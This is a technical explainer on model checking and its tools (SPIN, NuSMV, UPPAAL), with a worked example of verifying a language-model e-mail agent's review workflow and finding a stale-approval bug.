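# Model checking of AI systems: exhaustive verification of finite models against safety specifications

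## Finite models, temporal specifications and counterexamples

Model checking is a method of formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets its requirements. A program called a model checker explores every reachable state of a finite model of the system and decides whether the model satisfies a specification written as a formula in a temporal logic. If the model violates the formula, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates it. Here, "model" means a description of states and the transitions between them, not a language model.

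Model checking goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), which proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs and showed that the validity of such formulas is decidable for finite systems. Clarke and Emerson, in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (1982), and independently Queille and Sifakis in France, turned the idea into a practical checking procedure.

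Three of these founders, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, later received the Turing Award for the work. Their award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), describes a technique that was by then routine in parts of the hardware industry and was spreading to software. Researchers have also applied it to AI systems, including a NASA spacecraft agent in the 1990s and, in 2026, the workflows of programs in which a language model chooses the actions. In such work, the checker usually explores a finite description of what the agent can do, written by a person or extracted from code, rather than the agent itself.

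### States, transitions and runs

The usual mathematical form of a model is a Kripke structure, after the logician Saul Kripke. It has four parts, M = (S, S0, R, L):

- S is a finite set of states. A state gives one value to every variable of the model.
- S0 is the set of initial states, a subset of S.
- R is the transition relation, a set of pairs of states. The pair (s, t) belongs to R if the system can go from s to t in one step.
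- L is a labelling. It maps each state to the set of basic facts (atomic propositions) that are true there.

A run is an infinite sequence of states that starts in S0 and follows R at every step. Each state therefore needs at least one successor, which is why Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* requires R to be total. The modeller can represent a program that stops by giving its final state a transition to itself. Another option is to evaluate formulas over finite sequences. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of verification for language-model agents, because an agent's plan is a finite list of actions.

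A state may have several successors. The model does not specify which one the system will take, or even how likely each is, so the checker has to consider all of them. The method can be applied to agents only because it allows this nondeterminism. A small model cannot explain why a language model skips a step or why a human reviewer rejects a draft, but it can easily represent that either may happen.

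The modeller also decides what counts as one step. In an example from Pnueli's treatment of concurrent programs, an assignment that replaces y by f(y) can be modelled as one indivisible step or as two, the first copying y into a temporary variable and the second writing the result back. Another process can change y between the two steps, but even an exhaustive search of the one-step model will not find this interference, because the model excludes it. Pnueli leaves the choice to the user, who has to know which interruptions are possible in practice.

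### An e-mail agent

Suppose a program writes e-mail with a language model and shows drafts to a reviewer before sending them. A finite model of this program has two variables. The phase is idle, draft, review or send, and the flag "approved" is true or false, which gives eight states. Each state is written as its phase and flag, with 0 for false and 1 for true, so draft/1 is the draft phase with the flag true. The program starts in idle/0.

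The program goes from idle to draft, and from draft it can go to review. The reviewer then either approves, which takes the program to send and makes the flag true, or rejects, which takes it back to draft and makes the flag false. If the flag is already true, the program may also go straight from draft to send, a shortcut that a designer might have added so that an approved draft need not queue twice. After sending, the program returns to idle. The flag changes only when the reviewer approves or rejects, and keeps its value on every other transition, including the return from send to idle.

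| State | Next states, original model | Next states, repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| idle/0 | draft/0 | draft/0 |
| draft/0 | review/0 | review/0 |
| review/0 | send/1 or draft/0 | send/1 or draft/0 |
| send/1 | idle/1 | idle/0 |
| idle/1 | draft/1 | (unreachable) |
| draft/1 | review/1 or send/1 | (unreachable) |
| review/1 | send/1 or draft/0 | (unreachable) |
| send/0 | (unreachable) | (unreachable) |

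Following the middle column from idle/0 leads to seven of the eight states. The exception is send/0, because every transition into send either makes the flag true or requires that it is true already. (The right-hand column belongs to a repair that comes further down.)

### Linear temporal logic

Ordinary logic can describe a single state, e.g. "the phase is send and the flag is true". Requirements on agents are mostly about order, and for these one needs temporal operators. Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, introduce temporal logic as a tool for reasoning about sequences of states. In linear temporal logic (LTL) a formula is true or false at a position in one run. For formulas p and q:

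- X p ("next") is true if p is true at the next position.
- F p ("finally", or eventually) is true if p is true now or at some later position.
- G p ("globally", or always) is true if p is true now and at every later position.
- p U q ("until") is true if q is true now or later, and p is true at every position before that.
- p W q ("weak until") is true if p U q is true or G p is true. It drops the requirement that q ever happens.

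The future here includes the present. Pnueli deliberately chose this convention when he adapted an older logic of tenses. His 1977 system had only the operators F and G.

A model satisfies an LTL formula if the formula is true at the start of every run, so a model can fail both a formula and its negation. The e-mail model fails F send because the formula is false on the run where the reviewer rejects every draft. It also fails the negation, G ¬send, which is false on any run where a message goes out.

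Now to the requirement that no e-mail leaves without approval. The obvious formula is

G(send → approved).

The only reachable state with phase send is send/1, where the flag is true. The formula holds, and a developer in a hurry might stop there. But consider this run:

idle/0, draft/0, review/0, send/1, idle/1, draft/1, send/1, ...

The first message is reviewed and approved. The second goes directly from draft to send without review, because nothing reset the approval flag to false after the first. The formula is still true at every position of this run, since it only compares two variables within one state. It cannot check whether the flag refers to the current draft, because that depends on what happened earlier.

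A better formula describes the order of events:

G(draft → (¬send W review)).

Whenever the program is drafting, it must not send until it has been in review. At the second position of the run above, the program is in draft/0, and review follows at the third, so the weak until is true there. At the sixth position it is in draft/1 and at the seventh in send/1, with no review between them. The weak until is therefore false at the sixth position, which makes the whole formula false at the start. The first seven states are the counterexample, and no continuation of the run can make the formula true.

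They are also the shortest counterexample. The flag first becomes true on a transition from review to send, so the program has to complete one full round before it can take the shortcut.

The formula uses weak until instead of until (U) because U would also make it false if the program abandoned a draft without reviewing or sending it, which is harmless. Rejections need no special treatment, because a rejected draft returns to the draft phase and the G in front makes the requirement apply again from there.

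The repair sets the flag to false on the transition from send to idle, as shown in the right-hand column of the table. Only idle/0, draft/0, review/0 and send/1 remain reachable, and both formulas hold. No reachable draft state has the flag true, so the program can no longer take the shortcut. In the original model, the program could enter draft/1 only from idle/1, after sending an earlier message. Every run that used the shortcut without an intervening review therefore sent a message on a stale approval, so the designer may as well delete the shortcut.

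### Safety, liveness and fairness

Both formulas so far are safety properties, claims that something bad never happens. If a run violates a safety property, some finite beginning of the run already shows the violation. Pnueli worked with a closely related class that he called invariance, properties that hold in every accessible state. His invariance properties included mutual exclusion (two processes are never in their critical sections together), freedom from deadlock, and the absence of faults such as division by zero.

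An e-mail program that stays idle forever satisfies every safety property in this section. To rule it out one needs a liveness property, a claim that something good eventually happens. The simplest is F send: a message is eventually sent. The repaired model fails it. The counterexample is

idle/0, then draft/0, review/0, draft/0, review/0, ... without end,

that is, a reviewer who rejects every draft. No finite part of this run refutes the formula, as the next review might always end in approval. Only the infinite run does, and it has a finite description because it consists of one initial state and a loop of two.

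Is this a defect in the program? That depends on what one is willing to assume about the reviewer. Fairness conditions express such assumptions. They are claims that something happens again and again, and they restrict attention to the runs where it does. For concurrent programs Pnueli assumed that the scheduler never delays a process forever while the process is able to run. In LTL the combination GF p means that p is true infinitely often, and one can write a fairness assumption as a premise:

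(GF review → GF send) → F send.

The formula means that if a reviewer who is asked infinitely often also approves infinitely often, then a message goes out. The repaired model satisfies it because the only runs that never send a message alternate between draft and review forever, and the premise is false on those runs.

However, this premise is too close to the conclusion. An engineer can build a scheduler that gives every process a turn, but a reviewer may reject everything, whether it is a human with good reason or a language model without one. A sounder design changes the program, say by adding a counter that closes the task after the third rejection. The liveness property "the message is eventually sent or the task closed" then holds without any assumption about what the reviewer approves, though it still depends on the assumption, built into the model, that every review ends.

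### Computation tree logic

LTL formulas are about all runs, taken one at a time. Sometimes the requirement is that a certain future remains possible. In computation tree logic (CTL), which Clarke and Emerson introduced, a formula is true or false at a state, and one pictures the state as the root of a tree that branches wherever the system has a choice. Each temporal operator carries a path quantifier in front of it, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here"). So:

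- AG p means that p is true everywhere in the tree, i.e. p is invariant.
- AF p means that every path reaches a state with p, i.e. p is inevitable.
- EF p means that some path reaches a state with p, i.e. p is possible.
- EG p means that some path has p at every state.

The quantifiers A and E combine with X and U in the same way. In the repaired e-mail model, AF send is false at idle/0, for the reason already given. AG EF send is true, because the program can still reach a send from every state it can get into. This is often the more sensible requirement for an agent with a human in the loop, since it rules out dead ends without requiring anyone to approve.

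LTL and CTL can each express properties that the other cannot. Clarke and colleagues give AG EF start, "the system can always be restarted", as a CTL property that no LTL formula can express. CTL cannot express that something eventually holds on all fair runs, so Clarke, Emerson and Sistla redefined the quantifiers A and E to range over fair paths only. CTL\* contains both logics. Emerson describes the choice between linear and branching time as a long-running debate.

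The algorithm for checking a CTL formula labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the smallest parts and working up to the whole. The two formulas above are short enough to check by hand on the repaired model.

To evaluate EF send, the model checker first marks the states where send is true, which gives {send/1}. It then repeatedly adds states that have at least one successor in the set. This adds review/0, then draft/0, then idle/0, so all four reachable states are marked after three rounds. EF send is therefore true in every reachable state, and AG EF send is true in the initial state.

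For AF send, the procedure again begins with {send/1}, but it adds a state only if all its successors are in the set. The only predecessor of send/1 is review/0, whose other successor, draft/0, is not in the set. The procedure therefore adds no states and stops with {send/1}. The formula fails because idle/0 is not in this set.

Each round can only enlarge the set, and the model is finite, so the procedure always ends. Clarke and Emerson's original version took time proportional to the length of the formula times the square of the model's size. The 1986 algorithm by Clarke and colleagues is linear in both. At the time, their program checked state machines with several hundred states in seconds.

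### The search for a violating run

The standard method for checking LTL specifications uses automata. A specification φ describes a set of acceptable infinite runs, and the model satisfies φ if all its runs are in this set. Pnueli stated the problem this way in an appendix in 1977, as an inclusion between two sets of infinite sequences. It is easier to check whether any run of the model is in the set of unacceptable runs, and the algorithm does this in four steps.

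1. Negate the specification. The formula ¬φ is true of exactly those runs that violate φ.
2. Translate ¬φ into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences. It has some accepting states, and it accepts a sequence if it can read it in such a way that it visits an accepting state infinitely often.
3. Form the product of the model and the automaton. A state of the product is a pair (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. The product can move from (s, q) to (t, r) if the model can go from s to t and the automaton can go from q to r on reading the labels of t.
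4. Search the product for a cycle that is reachable from an initial pair and passes through an accepting state.

If a reachable cycle contains an accepting pair, following the path to the cycle and then repeating the cycle forever gives a run of the model that violates φ. The checker prints the path and the cycle as a counterexample. If there is no such cycle, no run violates φ. This holds because the graph is finite, so an infinite path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must return to at least one of them, and that pair lies on a cycle. Any violation of φ, even one that involves infinite behaviour, can therefore be demonstrated by a finite counterexample.

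To check F send on the repaired model, the checker builds an automaton for the negation, G ¬send. The automaton has a single accepting state q, which loops while send is false and has no move when send is true. The product therefore contains (idle/0, q), (draft/0, q) and (review/0, q), but no transition to send/1. The cycle between draft and review remains, and all its states are accepting, so the checker reports the run with endless rejections as a counterexample.

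Pnueli's own procedure for the claim "p is always eventually followed by q" is roughly equivalent. It amounts to deleting the states where q is true and checking whether a fair infinite path remains from a state where p is true.

A counterexample to a safety property does not need the cycle, because a finite prefix of a run is enough to show the violation. The model checker can therefore run a small monitor alongside the model and check whether the monitor can reach its bad state. For G(draft → (¬send W review)), the monitor has three states: clear, pending and violated (the bad state). It goes from clear to pending when it reads draft, from pending back to clear when it reads review, and from pending to violated when it reads send.

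On the original model, the search finds eight pairs. Seven are the reachable model states, each paired with clear or pending. The eighth is (send/1, violated), which a breadth-first search reaches through the seven-state stale-approval run. On the repaired model, the search finds four pairs, none of them violated. Because these are all the reachable pairs, the result proves that the repaired model satisfies the specification.

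The time LTL checking takes grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula. Clarke and colleagues consider the exponential factor tolerable because formulas are usually short and models very large. Model size is the bigger problem because it grows exponentially with the number of components and variables. Much of the design of programs such as SPIN, NuSMV and UPPAAL comes from efforts to limit this growth.

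Engineers often value the counterexample more than the verdict. Clarke writes that it is "impossible to overestimate the importance of this feature" and that some people use model checking only for this purpose. The early EMC checker could report that a universal formula was false but could not show why. Michael Browne added counterexamples to a successor program in 1984.

### Testing and theorem proving

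Testing runs the real system on some inputs and checks the output. It needs no model, which is a considerable advantage, but it covers only the runs that somebody tried. If each test of the e-mail program starts it afresh, sends one message and stops, no number of tests will reveal the stale approval, because the fault appears only with the second message of a session. Longer tests could also miss it, because the program must take the shortcut at the right moment, which a language model might rarely do. The checker explores every run of the model, so it does not depend on a tester thinking of the right one.

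In theorem proving, by contrast, the verifier uses axioms and rules of inference to derive the specification from a description of the program, either by hand or with a mechanical prover. The program may have infinitely many states, so one could prove something about an agent that handles any number of messages of any length. The proof takes ingenuity, and the e-mail example is just large enough to show where it is needed.

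Pnueli states the basic rule for invariants as induction, which requires showing that the property holds initially and that every transition preserves it. In the repaired model, we want to prove that the flag is false whenever the program is drafting, because this keeps the shortcut closed. The induction fails because the state idle/1 satisfies the property (the program is not drafting there) but leads to draft/1, which does not. Although idle/1 is unreachable, we cannot use that fact in the proof until we have proved it. The remedy is to prove the stronger property that the flag is false whenever the program is drafting or idle, which every transition preserves.

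Pnueli remarks that such strengthening is usually necessary, and a person has to find the right stronger claim. The model checker doesn't need one here because its search never reaches idle/1.

Emerson recalls that manual proofs worked for small programs but did not scale, and that they gave little help when a program was wrong, as most programs are. Theorists at the time were still slow to accept automated search, which Edsger Dijkstra called "an acceptable crutch".

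### What a pass means

When a model checker reports success, it has established that the model M satisfies the formula φ, written M ⊨ φ. If the checker is correct, no further testing of the model could overturn this result. Conclusions about a real agent depend on two further claims that the checker does not verify.

Model checking results apply to a system only if the model is faithful to it. In his part of the lecture, Sifakis calls for a checkable relation between system and model which guarantees that whatever holds for the model also holds for the system. He also recommends generating models automatically from system descriptions to avoid the errors of building them by hand. This is fairly straightforward for circuits, which he thinks probably explains why model checking succeeded quickly in hardware. For software, it requires a formal account of the programming language and then an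 abstraction that leaves out detail.

The e-mail model has no such basis. It does not represent the text of the message, so a program that asks the language model to rewrite the body after approval would fit the e-mail model and still send something nobody had read. An agent with command-line access would also fit the model, yet it could send mail without entering the phase labelled "send".

The other claim is that the formula captures the requirement. G(send → approved) passed even though it was the wrong formula. A tool can test whether a set of requirements is consistent, but Clarke and colleagues report no consensus even on what complete requirements would be. A formula can also pass vacuously, as G(draft → (¬send W review)) does in any model where the program never drafts.

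Language models do not obviously help here. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for agent verification and cite a benchmark in which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These figures come from a single benchmark and a planning language rather than LTL, so they may not hold for LTL. But an incorrect formula can still be well-formed, and the checker will accept it.

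A counterexample is easier to check against the real system than a pass. A developer can replay the seven states of the stale approval against the actual e-mail program. If the second message goes out, the fault is real, even if the model is wrong elsewhere. If it does not, the developer knows which step of the model is inaccurate. A pass has no run to replay, so confidence in it has to come from an argument about how the model was made.

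## State explosion and how SPIN, NuSMV and UPPAAL limit it

The number of states in a model grows exponentially with the number of its components. If one component has m states and another has n, the pair has up to m × n joint states. The e-mail agent has seven reachable states before its repair, so ten independent copies of it have

7^10 = 282,475,249

joint states. All of them are reachable, because each copy can move while the other nine stand still. Two more copies bring the total to almost 14 billion. The usual name for this growth is state explosion.

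Variables and queues have the same effect. Thirty true-or-false flags have over a billion combinations, and a queue that holds up to five messages, each of one of four kinds, has 1,365 possible contents. Small reductions also multiply. The repaired e-mail agent has four reachable states instead of seven, so ten copies have 4^10 = 1,048,576 joint states, about 270 times fewer than before.

If the ten agents do not affect each other, one can check a single copy without building the joint model. The joint model matters when the agents share something, such as a reviewer, a budget or a folder of files.

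Enumerating the inputs of a language model is out of the question. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens is

100,000^1,000 = 10^5000.

A checker could in principle go through all 10^5000 inputs, but at 10^18 inputs per second it would need 10^4982 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A finite model of an agent can instead replace the language model with a nondeterministic choice between a few outcomes. The number of states then depends on the program around the language model and may still be large.

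### SPIN

Gerard Holzmann began developing SPIN at Bell Labs in 1980. It checks concurrent processes that run at independent speeds and communicate through message channels or shared variables. The input language is Promela. The following process describes an agent that may, at every step, call a search tool, write a file or stop:

```
mtype = { search, write_file };
chan tools = [2] of { mtype };

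active proctype agent()
{
  do
  :: tools!search
  :: tools!write_file
  :: break
  od
}
```

Each line that begins with a double colon is an option, and SPIN explores every executable option. Sending a message is executable only while the channel, which holds two messages here, is not full. Holzmann stresses in *Using SPIN* that Promela is a modelling language, not a programming language. A model omits whatever does not affect the property and adds things an implementation lacks, such as worst-case assumptions about the environment. All variables have finite ranges and all channels have fixed capacities, so the model is always finite.

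SPIN stores each state it reaches explicitly, but it does not build the whole state graph before searching. It uses on-the-fly checking, which constructs the product of the model and the Büchi automaton for the negated formula during a depth-first search and stops at the first violation. Holzmann (1997) explains in *The Model Checker SPIN* that starting from the negated formula is practical because, if the model never exhibits even the beginning of the forbidden behaviour, the product is empty and there is nothing to search.

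SPIN uses two nested searches to find an accepting cycle. The outer search looks for reachable accepting states, and the inner search checks whether each one can reach itself. SPIN may visit a state twice but stores it only once, with two extra bits. Tarjan's algorithm for finding cycles would add 64 bits per state.

Even very small models can be worth checking. Holzmann describes a routine from a distributed operating system in which a client process could sleep forever. The designer wanted to know whether a proposed fix removed the fault. SPIN showed that the client could still sleep forever, because after waking it checked for its resource again without first retaking the lock. The model had no more than 300 reachable states, and the check took less than a tenth of a second.

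For larger models, the most important remedy is partial-order reduction. Take two processes that each set a variable of their own:

```
active proctype A() { bool x; x = 1 }
active proctype B() { bool y; y = 1 }
```

Suppose process A changes x from 0 to 1 and process B changes y from 0 to 1. If A goes first, the pair (x, y) goes from (0,0) to (1,0) to (1,1). If B goes first, it goes from (0,0) to (0,1) to (1,1). A full search visits all four states. If the order makes no difference to the specification, the search can let A go first and visit only three states. For ten such processes, the full search visits 2^10 = 1,024 states and the reduced search visits only eleven.

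Leaving out an order is safe only under certain conditions:

- The steps are independent. Neither can disable the other, and both orders lead to the same state.
- The steps that the search moves forward do not change anything the formula mentions. A search that always lets A go first never visits (0,1), so it would miss a violation of "y is never 1 while x is 0".
- The formula does not depend on the exact number of steps between two events, as formulas with the operator X often do.
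- The search does not postpone a process forever while others go round a cycle.

Before the search starts, SPIN checks the model's text for statements that qualify for partial-order reduction, such as those that use only variables local to one process. This avoids most of the reduction's overhead during the search.

How much the reduction saves depends on the model. In Holzmann's best case, an algorithm for electing a leader among processes in a ring, the state space grows linearly with the number of processes instead of exponentially. More typically, the reduction cuts memory and time by between 10 and 90 per cent. It achieves little if the processes constantly read and write the same variables, because few steps are then independent.

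An error in the reduction algorithm would make SPIN skip states without warning, so researchers have verified the algorithm with the theorem prover HOL.

SPIN can also store states more compactly. A model may have a huge number of joint states even though each process has only a few local ones. SPIN's compression option stores each local state once and refers to it by a short index in the joint records. This commonly saves 60 to 80 per cent of the memory. For a protocol model with over two million states, Holzmann reports that compression saved 62 per cent of the memory and increased the running time by about 15 per cent.

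If memory is still too small, the user can switch to bitstate hashing. SPIN then keeps a large array of bits, all initially zero, instead of storing the visited states. Two hash functions map each state to two positions in the array. When the search reaches a state, it checks the two bits. If both are one, it treats the state as already visited and backtracks. Otherwise it sets both bits to one and continues.

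Other states may already have set both of a new state's bits, in which case the search skips the new state and everything reachable only through it. A violation that SPIN reports in this mode is still real, because the path to it consists of actual steps of the model. But a search that finds no violation no longer proves that the model has none.

Holzmann measures such searches by their coverage, the share of reachable states they visit. Suppose a machine has 10^8 bytes of memory and the model has a million states of a thousand bytes each. An ordinary search fills the memory after a tenth of the states, whereas bitstate hashing can usually reach nearly all of them. For one data-transfer protocol with about 427,000 states, bitstate hashing achieved close to 100 per cent coverage with one per cent of the memory a full search would need.

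For the ten original e-mail agents and an array of 2^36 bits (8 gigabytes), a search with ideal hash functions can be expected to skip roughly 6,000 of the 282 million states. Coverage of 99.998 per cent is excellent for finding bugs, but the verdict would be wrong if even one skipped state were unsafe. Repeating the search with other hash functions lowers this risk but does not remove it.

None of these techniques stops the state space from growing. In Holzmann's example of a protocol that numbers its messages cyclically, the exact-search techniques together reduced memory by a factor of ten and time by a factor of twenty, but every increase in the range of numbers still enlarged the state space. He put the limit at a range of five to seven, depending on the machine. Part of the saving came from declaring sequences of steps indivisible, which requires the user to show by other means that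 this hides no errors.

SPIN is mature and now changes slowly. SPIN's *V6.Updates* dates partial-order reduction to version 2 in 1995 and multi-core support to version 5 in 2007. The latest stable release, 6.5.2, came out in December 2019.

### NuSMV and nuXmv

NuSMV works with whole sets of states at once. NuSMV's *Version 2.7.1* (2025) describes it as a re-implementation and extension of SMV, the first model checker based on binary decision diagrams. In its input language, the modeller declares variables and gives their initial and next values:

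```
VAR    phase : {idle, busy};
ASSIGN init(phase) := idle;
       next(phase) := case
                        phase = idle : {idle, busy};
                        TRUE         : idle;
                      esac;
```

An idle phase can stay idle or become busy, and a busy phase becomes idle in the next step. All variables normally update in the same step, which suits digital circuits.

A Boolean formula can describe a set of states by being true for exactly the states in the set, and it may be short even if the set is enormous. Each original e-mail agent needs three bits, two for the phase and one for the approval flag, and only one of the eight combinations is unreachable (sending without approval). The 282 million reachable joint states of ten agents are therefore exactly those in which no agent has this combination, which a short formula can express.

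A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores such a formula as a graph. Each node tests one bit and has one exit for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends in "true" or "false". All paths test the bits in the same order, and identical parts of the graph appear only once. For the ten agents, the diagram can test each agent's three bits in turn. As soon as one bit differs from the forbidden combination, the path moves on to the next agent. If all three match, it ends in "false". This takes three nodes per agent, thirty in total.

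The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the variables. Suppose the diagram tests the first bit of all ten agents, then the second bit of all ten, and then the third. After the first ten tests, any subset of the agents may have a first bit that matches the forbidden combination, and the diagram needs a separate continuation for each of the 2^10 subsets. The first bits alone therefore require more than a thousand nodes. With twenty agents they would require more than a million, compared with sixty for the whole diagram in the good order. Generally, bits that depend on each other should be close together. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so tools rely on heuristics.

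The transition relation R is also a set, namely of pairs of states, so a BDD can represent it with two copies of the bits, one for the current state and one for the next. The successors of a set Z are

Next(Z) = { t : there is an s in Z with (s, t) in R }.

The checker starts with the initial states and keeps adding successors until the set no longer changes. It can detect this immediately because each formula has exactly one diagram for a fixed variable order. The procedure is like marking states for EF send, but it works forwards and never lists the states individually.

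The 1992 journal version of *Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) applies the method to simple processor pipelines with four registers. With 12 bits per register, a pipeline has about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. The diagram for the transition relation grew only linearly with the number of bits, because the variables for each bit position were adjacent in the order and only a fixed number of signals passed from one position to the next. An 8-bit version that computed exclusive-or needed 42,000 nodes and about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time.

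The method would have failed if the pipeline could multiply, because, as Burch and colleagues point out, multiplier circuits have no efficient BDDs. This suggests that the method would also work poorly on neural networks, which consist largely of multiplications and sums.

The record number of states checked rose quickly in those years. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) lists 20 states for a protocol in 1983, then several thousand, then 10^20 and 10^100 with BDDs, and more than 10^1300 in the paper's own example, which also used abstraction. State counts are a poor guide to difficulty. The last example is a circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each, which are all alike and account for 2^4096, or about 10^1233, combinations. A program with a few million irregular states can be harder to check.

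NuSMV also offers bounded model checking, which needs no BDDs. It answers a narrower question: does the model have a counterexample of at most k steps? For the specification G p, the checker builds the formula

I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬p(s₀) ∨ ... ∨ ¬p(sₖ)).

Here I(s₀) means that s₀ is an initial state, and the last part means that p is false in at least one of the states. The checker passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true. If the solver finds states s₀ to sₖ that satisfy the formula, they contain a counterexample. If it shows that no such states exist, the model has no counterexample of k steps or fewer.

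For a liveness property such as F p, the formula must also require a loop back from the last state:

I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬p(s₀) ∧ ... ∧ ¬p(sₖ) ∧ (R(sₖ, s₀) ∨ ... ∨ R(sₖ, sₖ)).

A bounded check that passes up to k steps can still miss a violation that takes longer. The stale approval takes six steps, so a bounded check of the e-mail agent passes for k = 5 and fails for k = 6. A pass is a proof only if k reaches a completeness bound, a number of steps within which any violation must appear. For G p, k is large enough if every reachable state can be reached within k steps. The number of states minus one is always enough, but it is far too large to be useful in most models, and finding the smallest sufficient k can be as hard as solving the original verification problem.

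Pnueli's induction can also prove a property, but a person had to find a suitably strengthened version of the property first. The IC3 algorithm, which is included in NuSMV's successor nuXmv, searches for one automatically. nuXmv also accepts models with unbounded integers and real numbers, for which it uses an SMT solver (roughly, a SAT solver that also handles arithmetic). Such models can have infinitely many states, so the search may never end.

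NuSMV's *Version 2.7.0* refers to the results of the 2015 Hardware Model Checking Competition for nuXmv's performance on finite models. Those results are too old to show how nuXmv compares with current rivals. nuXmv is still being developed. Its *Release notes* date version 2.1.0 to November 2024, and Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *New API and bug fixes* announces an interface through which other programs can call nuXmv. The description of this interface is dated 2 April 2026 (Fondazione Bruno Kessler, 2026). NuSMV now mostly receives maintenance, and its September 2025 release only repaired compilation on macOS. NuSMV remains open source, whereas nuXmv is free only for academic and non-commercial use.

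### UPPAAL

SPIN and NuSMV count steps, which have no duration. Checking a requirement such as "the agent stops within eight minutes" requires a model of time. UPPAAL, a joint project of the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg, checks timed automata, which are finite automata with real-valued variables called clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition may have a guard, such as x ≥ 2, and may reset clocks to zero. A location (a node of the automaton) may have an invariant, such as x ≤ 5, which limits how long the automaton can stay there. The user draws several such automata, which communicate through channels and shared variables, and writes specifications in part of a timed version of CTL.

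A state consists of the current locations, the variable values and the exact clock values, so there are infinitely many states. UPPAAL therefore groups clock values into zones, each defined by bounds on single clocks and on differences between two clocks.

Suppose an agent takes between two and five minutes to draft an answer, and a reviewer then takes at most three minutes to check it. Clock x measures the time spent in the current phase, and clock y measures the time since the start.

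1. During drafting, both clocks start at zero and advance together until x is at most 5. The zone is 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 and y = x.
2. The transition to checking has the guard x ≥ 2 and resets x. Immediately afterwards, the zone is x = 0 and 2 ≤ y ≤ 5.
3. During checking, both clocks advance again until x is at most 3. The zone is 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 and 2 ≤ y − x ≤ 5.

These zones cover every possible timing of the two phases. In the last zone, y is at most 5 + 3 = 8, so the task always ends within eight minutes.

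UPPAAL stores a zone as a difference-bound matrix. One adds a fictitious clock, written 0, whose value is always zero, so that every bound takes the form "row minus column is at most this number". The matrix for the last zone is:

| | 0 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **x** | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| **y** | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The 8 in the bottom row means y − 0 ≤ 8, which follows from y − x ≤ 5 and x − 0 ≤ 3. A shortest-path algorithm tightens all the other entries in the same way. (The full matrix also records whether each bound is strict.) UPPAAL can then check whether one zone lies inside another by comparing their entries. If it reaches a location with a zone that lies inside one it has already explored there, with the same values of the variables, it doesn't need to explore further from the new state.

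There could still be infinitely many zones. If an agent repeats a loop that takes exactly one minute and resets x but never y, then y − x is 1 after the first round, 2 after the second, and so on, and each value gives a new zone. However, guards and invariants compare clocks only with constants in the model. If the largest constant is 8, every guard and invariant gives the same result whether y is 9 or 900. UPPAAL can therefore drop bounds beyond the largest constant, a step called extrapolation. Each matrix entry is then either "no bound" or a whole number from −8 to 8, strict or not. This makes 35 possibilities per entry, so there are finitely many matrices. The argument assumes that guards compare single clocks with whole numbers. Guards on the difference between two clocks need more care.

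The number of possible matrices is finite but can still be too large to search exhaustively. With two clocks, a matrix has six entries outside the diagonal, so each location can have up to 35^6, or 1.8 billion, matrices. With three clocks, it has twelve such entries, and the bound rises to 3.4 × 10^18. Real models reach only a tiny fraction of these, but the number grows steeply with each added clock, in addition to the growth from locations and variables.

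Since 2011, development versions of UPPAAL have included a statistical engine that estimates probabilities from random simulated runs instead of checking exhaustively. UPPAAL's *Changelog* describes "hybrid" clocks, which exhaustive checking ignores and only the statistical engine uses. Readers of a study that used UPPAAL therefore need to know which engine produced the result. The changelog also lists an August 2013 fix to an operation on difference-bound matrices, so the checker's correctness cannot be taken for granted.

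### Abstraction and refinement

If a model is too large for any of these tools, one can check a smaller abstraction of it instead. Let h be a function that maps each state of the original model M to a state of the abstract model M′. It may map many states to the same one, as long as they agree on the basic facts in the specification. M′ is an over-approximation of M if two further conditions hold:

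- If s is an initial state of M, then h(s) is an initial state of M′.
- If M can go from s to t, then M′ can go from h(s) to h(t).

Every run of M then has a counterpart in the abstract model M′, though M′ may have additional runs. An LTL formula that is true on all runs of M′ is therefore true on all runs of M. Clarke and colleagues prove this for a larger logic that contains LTL and allows the path quantifier A but not E. A property such as AG EF send does not carry over, because the path that reaches a send in M′ may be one of the additional runs.

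An example is an agent that deletes old files after making a backup. It goes from idle to copying, then to "ready with a backup", then to "deleted with a backup", and back to idle. The specification is that it never reaches "deleted without a backup". The model includes that state and one that leads to it, "ready without a backup", but the agent never reaches either.

To save a state, we merge the two ready states into one. The merged state inherits the transitions of both, so it leads to both deleted states. The checker now returns a counterexample: idle, copying, ready, deleted without a backup. This run is impossible in the original model, because after copying, the agent is ready with a backup and can only reach "deleted with a backup" from there. The counterexample is spurious, meaning it exists only in the abstraction.

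Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, introduced by Clarke, Grumberg and three co-authors in 2000, automates the repair:

1. Check the abstract model. If it satisfies the specification, so does the original, and the procedure ends.
2. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the original model. If the replay succeeds, the violation is real, and the procedure ends.
3. If the replay gets stuck, find the abstract state where this happens. Separate the original states that the replay can reach from those that would allow the next step, and go back to the first step.

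In the example, the replay gets stuck in the merged ready state. Splitting that state restores the two original states, and the second check passes. On a finite model, the loop always ends because each spurious counterexample splits at least one abstract state. In the worst case, it ends with the original model and no reduction in the number of states.

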